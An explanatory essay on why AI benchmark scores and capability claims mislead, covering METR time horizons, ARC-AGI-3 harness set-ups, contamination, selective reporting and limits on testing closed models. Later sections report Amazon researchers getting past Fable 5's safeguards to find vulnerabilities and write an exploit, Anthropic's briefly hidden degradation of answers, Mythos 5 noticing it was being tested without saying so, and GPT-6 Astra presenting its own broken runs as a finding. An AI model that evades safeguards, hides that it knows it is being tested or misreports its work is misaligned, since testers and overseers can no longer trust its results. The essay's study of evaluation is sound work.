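METR's estimate of a given model's time horizon is less certain than the trend across models. In January, METR (2026) had measured how long humans take on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its set that last eight hours or more, and had estimated the other times. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which is one reason it needed harder tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time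 changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

Journalists and bloggers have often dropped these conditions. In February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) attributed to METR the finding that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had measured the length of certain tasks, and ability need not double when that length does. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes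 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Another article, *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*, defines the time horizon as the length of task a model can "reliably complete". In the next sentence it gives the success rate as 50%, which few people would call reliable.

After the November update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported, citing the news site The Information, that models could complete tasks that take an expert about a working week. The headline leaves out the success rate, and 27 hours is well short of a 40-hour week. However, the headline also mentions that models fail on judgement, and the article explains why that matters.

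Even simple numbers can change when they are repeated. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months. METR gives about seven months for its original data, which ran from 2019 to 2025. The four-month figure may describe only the more recent models, but the article doesn't specify the period the figure covers.

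Many people who see the chart will never read METR's explanations. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing it endlessly, often with the suggestion that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Derek Thompson reports that Sydney Von Arx of METR told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. It is hard to think of an experiment that would refute the claim that AI is getting twice as good, whereas a skilled tester with METR's tasks could refute the claim of a 27-hour horizon.

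### Scores and professional work

METR's update included tasks that software can't easily score. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI tested models on its own everyday work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026). It graded each output on the criteria it would use to judge an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

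That does not mean the models could do 65% of the work, since Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The code ran, so an automatic check might well have passed it, but a manager would have sent the report back.

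*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November, again with grading by hand. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble picking out the most important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Anyone relying on the index would have expected the two models to be about equally useful to Epoch.

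Epoch is one small research organisation, and it grades work to its own taste, including in charts. It also removed a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try. That makes sense for a test of what models can't yet do, but the scores therefore understate how much of Epoch's work models can handle.

A different choice of tasks can even reverse the ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on the benchmark's 206 tasks, which come from fields such as chip design, law and finance, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. They deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate, where they expect the best models to matter less. The Epoch and GDPx results can both be right because each is about particular tasks, but this means "professional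 work" is not a single thing at which one model is simply better.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to quantify the gap between benchmarks and work. He used scores on Epoch's index to estimate time horizons like METR's, then compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks inside those companies. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. I would not put much weight on the exact ratios, because Naam estimated the horizons rather than measuring them and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But estimation error alone is unlikely to explain ratios this large.

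### When broad wording is fair

A company could reasonably reply that nobody wants a launch page made up entirely of test conditions, and that broad wording is fair when many different tests give similar results. Any one benchmark may contain faulty questions or questions that a model can answer from memory. Those flaws become a less likely explanation for a model's success if it also does well on tests with different questions, formats and graders. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends in fields outside software, although the horizons themselves differed a lot. The claim that "AI models are improving quickly at many kinds of task" is well supported, even though it is vague.

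I think this reply is right about progress but weaker about how good a model is in absolute terms, because tests that share a flaw can agree and still mislead. Most large benchmarks use questions that a computer can mark, so even a hundred of them may reveal little about work that depends on judgement. That would explain how two models could tie on Epoch's index and then differ by 17 points on Epoch's own work. Agreement between tests is also weaker evidence when the company picks them, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o.

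Broad comparisons with an older model need less support than broad comparisons with people. If a new model beats its predecessor on nearly every test, "better" is a fair summary, even if nobody can say by how much. A claim that a model "matches industry standards" needs a comparison with what professionals in some industry produce.

Salaudeen and colleagues suggest that developers of AI for critical areas such as healthcare should have to state, before deployment, which capability claims their tests support and why. Under a similar rule for launch pages, OpenAI could keep its heading but would have to add which professionals judged the outputs, on which tasks, and what share of the work those professionals would have accepted from a colleague.

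## Why one benchmark yields several scores for one model

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got two different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of small puzzle games. Both are correct, because the model was run with different software for each. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) explains that it scored 100% with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next, and 70.3% with the standard software that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, uses to compare models from different companies.

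An outsider could therefore rerun the test, get 70%, and wrongly conclude that OpenAI had exaggerated. Similar confusion can arise with almost any benchmark, because the score can change with any choice in the test set-up, the selection of questions, or the method of averaging.

### Two ways to play the same games

In ARC-AGI-3, the model sees a coloured grid, makes a move and sees what changed. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two completed. The foundation tests companies' models on 55 unpublished games.

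The score is not the share of games that the model wins. For each completed level, the foundation compares the model's number of moves, a, with the number that a typical successful human needed, h. The level score is

S = (h/a)²

with a cap slightly above the human standard. If the human needed 10 moves and the model took 20, the model gets 25%. If it took 100, it gets 1%. Unfinished levels get nothing, later levels count for more, and the final score is the average across games. A model could score 70.3% by finishing every level with about 19% more moves than the human. It could also get there by matching the human on most games and failing the others completely.

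Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the launch in March, 0.5%. ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools because it had concluded that scores achieved with helper software mostly reflect how well the software's human authors understand particular games. It had hired researchers to write such software for three of the public games, then tested it on games the researchers hadn't seen. One program raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it.

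OpenAI objected to the standard set-up for ARC-AGI-3 in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that it uses the same approach for everyone, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

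By September the foundation was publishing results for both set-ups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs for GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor. The "reasoning effort" setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts, and the "provider adapter" is the set-up that preserves its reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard set-up | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard set-up | Cost, provider adapter |
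|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

All eight scores for this one model on this one benchmark are correct. Reasoning effort affects the score greatly when the model keeps losing track of its earlier reasoning, but hardly at all otherwise. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7% with the adapter even when the effort was set to "none". The higher scores also cost less because the model finished the games in fewer moves, so OpenAI did not get 99.9% simply by spending more on computing.

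The adapter score is the better guide to what the model can do in practice, because the two memory settings match how people use the model in ChatGPT. ARC Prize originally worried about software that contains hints, and these settings contain none. The standard set-up helps with comparisons because it treats every model alike, although deleting the reasoning may hurt some models more than others.

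The choice of set-up can change which model ranks first, so Anthropic and OpenAI could each truthfully claim to lead on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports standard set-up scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2, 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.46% for Argon. The page doesn't name the set-up, but the OpenAI and Google figures match the adapter scores, so the Anthropic figure is probably an adapter score too.

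Comparing two models is misleading when their scores come from different set-ups. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many news reports compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web, which admits that it made the same comparison, points out that Sol's figure came from the standard set-up and Astra's from the adapter. With the standard set-up for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

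### Questions, prompts and tools

Companies don't always use the whole benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, but Anthropic's launch figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 489 of them, and OpenAI for some time reported results on 477. Omitting tasks can change the score even if a company did so for technical reasons. Suppose a model solves 70% of the 477. Its score on all 500 would be 66.8% if it failed the other 23 tasks and 71.4% if it solved them.

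The prompt also affects the score. In its 2024 announcement of GPT-4o, OpenAI reported 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. It had asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, but the rival scores came from tests without that instruction. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, as Chan points out, which cut its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI's caption disclosed the instruction, but it was less clear that the other models were tested without it.

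Tools and a bigger token budget together made a larger difference to Claude Mythos Preview's score on Humanity's Last Exam. A score with tools measures the model's ability to find and use help as well as what it knows. Customers may want exactly that, but the score is hard to compare with an older one from a model without tools.

### Three governments, one maths test

Even testers who try to run the same test can get different results. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. Meta had published the model's weights, so the institutes did not have to depend on a company's service. All three showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*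 gives their results:

| Institute | First score | After joint debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% |

The institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together to find out why their scores differed. The main causes were the limit on how much the model could write and the way the software extracted the final answer from the text. A model can solve a problem and still get no credit if it reaches the limit before giving its answer or writes the answer in a form the software doesn't recognise.

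Could the original gap have been luck? A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its makers might have asked. If a model can answer a share p of such questions, its score on n of them will typically miss p by about one standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The score falls within two standard errors of p about 95% of the time. The institutes' report gives no question count, but GSM8K's usual test set has 1,319 questions. With that count, the formula gives standard errors of 0.6 points for the British score and 0.5 for the American one, the same margins that the institutes published, and 0.8 for Singapore's first score. The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is about one point for Singapore's first score and the American one. The gap between them was 6.5 points, far too large to be due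 to chance. Chance is an even less likely explanation because the institutes used the same questions.

After the debugging, the Singaporean and American scores were 0.2 points apart. The British score was still 1.6 points below the American one, or about two standard errors. This gap may be due to chance, or it may come from the worked examples in the prompt, since only the Americans and Singaporeans used the same set.

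Meta had reported 96.8% for this model. A tester who stopped at 89.9% might have accused Meta of inflating its score by about seven points, although the error was in the tester's code. Three national institutes found the error, but they needed weekly meetings, a public test and a model that each could run freely.

The institutes also ran SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. For this test they deliberately wrote different prompts, so the differences between their scores were not mistakes that debugging could fix. The British institute gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model got an F1 score, which rewards answers for being both accurate and complete, of 73.3. Singapore's institute gave basic instructions and four examples, and got 77.5. The American institute had the model reason step by step, spent more time improving the prompt, and got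 82.7.

For ARC-AGI-3, which has only 55 games, the same formula gives a score of 70.3% a standard error of at most about 6 points. This is an upper limit because games can earn partial credit, which reduces the spread. The 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores is therefore real. Fable 5.2's 11-point lead over Astra on the standard set-up is less certain, since the standard error of that gap could be as high as 8 points.

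### More than one attempt

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model may fail a question and then solve it on the next try. If it has a chance p of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 30% of the time on one attempt succeeds at least once in five attempts 83% of the time, since 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. Counting any success in five attempts therefore nearly triples the score without any change in the model.

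This assumes that every question is equally hard for the model. If the model scores 30% because it always solves three questions in ten and never solves the other seven, extra attempts don't raise its score. Real models fall between these two cases, as GPT-5 did on METR's two-hour tasks, so extra attempts help with only some questions.

OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra include a score of 99.2% on a reverse-engineering benchmark, SRE-Bench, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes with the condition "within four attempts". Assuming independent attempts, a model that solved 70% of tasks on one attempt could reach 99.2% in four if all the tasks were equally hard. If some tasks were harder than others, the single-attempt rate would have to be higher. The single-attempt score, which is the relevant one for someone who plans to run the model once, must therefore be between 70% and 99.2%.

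Testers can also combine the attempts in several ways. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each yes-or-no question correctly and tries each question five times. Its average score is 60%. If the tester takes the majority answer for each question, the score is about 68%. If one correct answer in five is enough, the score is 99%.

Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds makes sense when an easy check can identify a correct attempt, as with a formal proof or a program that has to pass known tests. It also makes sense for hacking, because an attacker may need to get in only once. It would be badly misleading for medical advice, because a patient can't tell which of five answers is right.

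### The best of many variants

A company can also get a lucky score by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. Suppose each of ten variants would answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run. On a test with 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best variant will tend to score about 75%. The extra five points would be luck, even if the company reported the score honestly.

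In practice the gain is often smaller, because variants of one model tend to get the same questions right. The highest-scoring variant may also really be better than the others. A company can check this by testing that variant again on new questions, where a lucky variant's score will tend to fall back towards 70%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this kind of selection on LMArena, a leaderboard where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The study found that LMArena let a few companies test many private variants and publish only the results they chose. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, luck alone would put the top score about two standard errors above their true score, on average.

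The study also found that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with public weights together received about 30%. A company can use this data to train a model on the sort of questions that LMArena's users ask. LMArena disputed the study's estimate of how much private testing raises scores. It keeps collecting votes after a model's release, and these gradually correct a score that began too high by chance.

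Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversation and entered it on LMArena, where it ranked second. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. More votes would not have solved this problem, because the two rankings were for different versions of the model.

### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training material. It can happen by accident, since developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where many benchmarks are published. If a model could solve 60% of a test without memorised answers but has memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions, it will score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 64%. An independent tester who reruns the test with the same questions will also get 64%, so a successful rerun does not rule out contamination.

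Developers can look for contamination by searching their training data for long strings of words from the test, though this misses paraphrases and translations. Companies rarely release the data, so outsiders usually have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. They can give the model the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. They can also change the names and numbers in a problem, which should make little difference to a model that can do the maths.

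A stronger method is to write new questions of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, writing about 1,200 new problems matched to the originals for difficulty. Some models' accuracy dropped by up to 8% on the new problems, and models that were better at reproducing GSM8K's text tended to drop further. The leading models showed little or no drop, so they could do the maths even though many of them had probably seen GSM8K questions in training.

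A model's reasoning sometimes shows that it learned about a benchmark in training. ARC-AGI-3's predecessors used coloured grids, which testers send to a model as grids of numbers. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on one of them, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. These colours match the numbers, but the prompt included neither the colours nor the benchmark's name. The model had clearly learned about the benchmark in training, but this does not show that it had seen the private test questions, and ARC Prize does not say that it had.

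ARC Prize worries that a developer can train for a test without seeing it. A model can generate puzzles in the style of the public examples, solve them, check its solutions with software, and train on the correct ones. After millions of puzzles, a private test of the same type may contain little that is new to the model. The foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. For ARC-AGI-3, it published only 25 games, kept 110 private, and deliberately made the private ones different from the public ones, since secrecy alone doesn't prevent this kind of training.

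### The dispute over o3

The dispute over OpenAI's o3 model involved doubts about both contamination and set-up. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard maths problems. No other model had scored above 2%. In January 2025, it became widely known that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI, which had not made this clear earlier, said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI also said it was holding back some problems for independent checks.

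After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10% on Epoch's own test, 15 points below the score OpenAI had reported. OpenAI's test had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290, so the gap was about four standard errors and luck is a poor explanation. The two tests used different sets of problems, and Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used better software around the model or more computing power. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December, said that the public version was a different, smaller model. Given these differences, the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, although some people took it that way. OpenAI's December chart had included a lower score, close to Epoch's, for a run with less computing power.

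No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems. The 25.2% was probably a real result for a model and a computing budget that the public never got. Outsiders had little way to confirm this, because they could not test that model and the company that reported the score had access to most of the answers. The scores are now out of date, since GPT-6 Astra has reached 98% on the hardest tier.

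### How often companies overstate their scores

Famous disputes are a biased sample because people rarely write about scores that match. Epoch AI made a more systematic comparison using GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science benchmark. It compared the published scores of one leading model from each of eight developers with the scores from its own tests.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
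|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. It also found no sign that companies had raised their scores by taking a majority vote over many attempts. Meta's published GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick held up reasonably well, even though Meta had submitted a different version of the model to LMArena.

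The comparison could not have detected small exaggerations. Epoch would have flagged a score only if it differed from its own by about two standard errors, or more than 6 points for Claude Opus 4.1. If every company had gained five points by picking the best of ten variants, Epoch would have flagged only GPT-5 and Grok 4. Excluding the Mistral figure, which came from another tester, leaves seven self-reported scores. Six are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. A difference that small could be chance, but it would probably be larger if companies generally inflated their scores by five points or more.

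The result also applies only to one benchmark, GPQA, whose scores are easy to reproduce. Its multiple-choice questions leave little room for disagreement over grading and don't require the model to remember a long game. Companies' scores could match Epoch's on GPQA and still differ widely from them on a test like ARC-AGI-3. Because Epoch used the same questions as the companies, contamination would have raised both sets of scores.

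Epoch could check only scores that companies had chosen to publish or endorse, and only for models that outsiders could use. It could not have tested a model like the December 2024 version of o3, which OpenAI had announced but not released.

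## What outsiders cannot see or rerun in a closed model

Epoch AI could check companies' GPQA scores because it could use the same models. Outsiders often can't rerun a test on a closed model, either because the company doesn't provide the access the test requires or because the model has changed since the company published its claim.

### Four levels of access

| Access | What the tester gets | Claims the tester can check |
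|---|---|---|
| Public service | Answers from the released product, including the effects of its safeguards | What customers get, such as the product's score on a public benchmark |
| Extra settings or versions | A model without safeguards, its full reasoning, or the probabilities behind its answers | What the model itself can do, sometimes before release |
| Weights and internals | The model itself, to run, inspect and retrain | Whether an ability exists that ordinary prompts don't bring out |
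| Records and staff | Logs, unpublished results, training records and interviews | Whether the company ran the tests it describes and reported them fairly |

The publicly available service is a poor guide to a model's limits. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that safeguards can hide what the model can do, and that limits on the number of requests can leave testers with too few results for reliable statistics.

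A company can reveal capabilities that a model's safeguards hide by giving testers a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and by switching off the filters around it. It can also reduce the number of attempts testers need by sharing the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. A tester who sees only the answers needs about 84 attempts to estimate that figure with a standard error of 5 percentage points, since √(0.3 × 0.7/84) ≈ 0.05. If the model answers without reasoning first, a tester who sees the probabilities can get the 30% from a single response.

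Even someone with the weights can't tell how the company ran its own tests. Public documents rarely give enough detail to show whether a company softened or withheld bad results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say auditors should see governance records, training processes and the allocation of computing power, and should interview staff. They propose four levels of assurance. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they don't consider the top two levels feasible yet.

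Outside evaluators usually have limited access to closed models. According to Charnock and colleagues, they can often only send requests and read the output, and they may be unable to verify the limited information the company gives them. They also tend to get days rather than weeks for testing. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. By comparison, the three national institutes that tested Llama on school maths needed weekly meetings to find an error that changed the score by about six points.

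### The restrictions on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, which has the same weights and fewer safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened requests to Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, if a classifier flagged a request about hacking or biology, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with building frontier language models, but Anthropic would make the answers worse without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage from the 319-page system card. The passage lists three possible methods: changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal calculations, and retraining a small part of the model.

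According to the passage, this would affect an estimated 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and made all the affected requests, Anthropic would be weakening at least 30% of their answers (0.03/0.1). AI developers probably send more traffic than average, so the true share may be lower. Still, a group that tests models on AI research could have met the restriction in far more than 0.03% of its requests.

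If such a group had asked Fable 5 to design a system for training large models and got a bad design, the group could not have told whether Fable 5 lacked the ability or Anthropic had weakened the answer. Repeating the request would not have helped, because the safeguard could have acted again. Mistaking a weakened answer for a lack of ability would also have favoured Anthropic's conclusion, in the same system card, that Mythos 5 is not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. Anyone who used Fable 5 to check that conclusion would have been testing a model that was worse at AI research than the underlying weights.

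Anthropic had disclosed that the restriction existed, but testers who tried to avoid it by not asking about building language models could not have been sure of succeeding. The blog post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) argues that the border between that work and other AI research, including much safety research, is extremely blurry. It also predicts that the classifiers will flag many harmless requests, as Anthropic's earlier ones had.

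Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes critics including former Anthropic employees and people who usually side with the company on safety. The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, with a notice, as flagged requests about hacking and biology already did.

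Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the restriction, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). People can probe a visible safeguard, presumably by rewording a request until it gets through, so making it robust takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, with few false alarms, and release the model sooner. This is a real advantage, but honest testers can't see a hidden safeguard either.

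A changelog entry dated 11 June records that Anthropic replaced the original passage in the system card, so readers who want the old wording have to find it in quotations like Willison's. The changelog also lists a correction from 25 June, when Anthropic changed the summary's rating of the model's misalignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section.

### Withdrawn, then changed again

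On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains. The government's letter gave no details of its concern.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic, many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, the bypass did not expose any unusual ability. But while Fable 5 was offline, the public could not test whether the same method would have got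 more out of it.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the July product could do worse than the June one on a coding benchmark even with identical weights. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred work in areas such as virology. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

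A score for "Fable 5" means little without a date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding if the assumptions stop holding. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep access to the same model after the company has replaced it, so that others can repeat the tests.

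Companies don't always announce changes. Earlier in 2026, developers complained that Anthropic had quietly altered its programming tool, Claude Code, and made it worse, according to Goldman. Such complaints are weak evidence by themselves, since users may have moved to harder tasks or had bad luck. A tester with dated scores from a fixed set of tasks could provide stronger evidence, but would still have to work out whether a drop came from the weights, the safeguards or the surrounding software. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that AI companies have not clearly promised to avoid hidden interventions in a model's answers, and that outsiders would find it very hard to detect them.

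### How testers scored a model that would not answer

Visible blocks cause problems too, but testers can measure their effects. On GPQA Diamond, the testing firm Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.6% when refusals counted as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the higher score put Fable 5 in second place and the lower score put it in 94th.

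The two scores also allow an estimate of Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered itself. The 37.6-point gap consists of refused questions that Opus 4.8 got right, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the test and answered at most 62.4%. It got 55.6% of the whole test right, so its accuracy on the questions it answered was at least 55.6/62.4, or 89%. This assumes that the two scores differ only in how Vals AI treated refusals. The refused questions may also have been harder or easier than the rest. Even so, Fable 5 was clearly much better at science than 94th place suggests. If Anthropic had silently weakened the answers instead of blocking them, Vals AI would have had only the low score.

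Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index was nearly the same under either treatment of refusals, at 75.1% and 74.9%. But the refusals were concentrated in particular fields, and Vals AI found that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Opus 4.8 sometimes took over from Fable 5 in the middle of a task. Anthropic's software recorded these switches in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search for them. A tester who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with work that Opus 4.8 had done.

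### Models the public never gets

Members of the public could not test Mythos 5, though Anthropic gave access to chosen testers such as METR. The public could still check some claims about it indirectly, because Anthropic found that Fable 5 scores about the same where its safeguards don't act. Someone who doubted Mythos 5's maths scores could therefore test Fable 5. This doesn't work for hacking, where the safeguards limit Fable 5 to about the performance of Opus 4.8, so the public could not test Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 was the best model in the world at cybersecurity.

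Sometimes even the company tests a different version from the one it releases. For several of its biological and chemical tests, Anthropic used an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5. It expected this version's abilities to be broadly similar to the final model's, but did not compare the two directly. This is a reasonable guess, because a helpful-only version is meant to show what a model can do without refusals, but only someone with access to both versions could confirm it.

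Companies also make claims about models they have not released in any form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, includes notes on its coverage of unreleased models. Outsiders can't rerun anything on such a model, though they may be able to check something it produced, such as a formal proof.

### Hidden reasoning and unknown training data

Frontier models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, but outside evaluators only sometimes get to read it. The reasoning can help show why a model failed. If the model made an honest attempt and got something wrong, the task was probably too hard for it, but if it decided not to help, its low score is weak evidence of its ability. ARC Prize read Gemini 3's reasoning and noticed that the model knew about ARC Prize's benchmark.

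However, the written reasoning is incomplete evidence. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity and found that the model was sometimes aware of being tested or graded but did not write this down. An outsider would need access to the model's internals to discover that.

Anthropic describes the training data for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. An outsider who suspects that the data contains a benchmark's questions can't search it to check. Anthropic's web crawler does not collect pages that require a login, so a benchmark kept behind a login is less likely to be in the training data, but one of the private datasets could still contain its questions. *Behold Mythos!* lists the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), the architecture and the training methods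 as undisclosed too.

### Terms of use and cost

To use Fable 5 at its launch, testers had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Anthropic wanted the data to study and stop attempts to get around the safeguards. ARC Prize refused to run its verified tests on those terms, because doing so would have left its private games on Anthropic's computers. Both had good reasons, but as a result Fable 5 had no verified ARC score at launch. ARC Prize has since published scores for Fable 5.2.

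Terms of use can also make researchers wary of testing safeguards, because testing requires them to behave much as an attacker would. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers who test in good faith and follow established practice.

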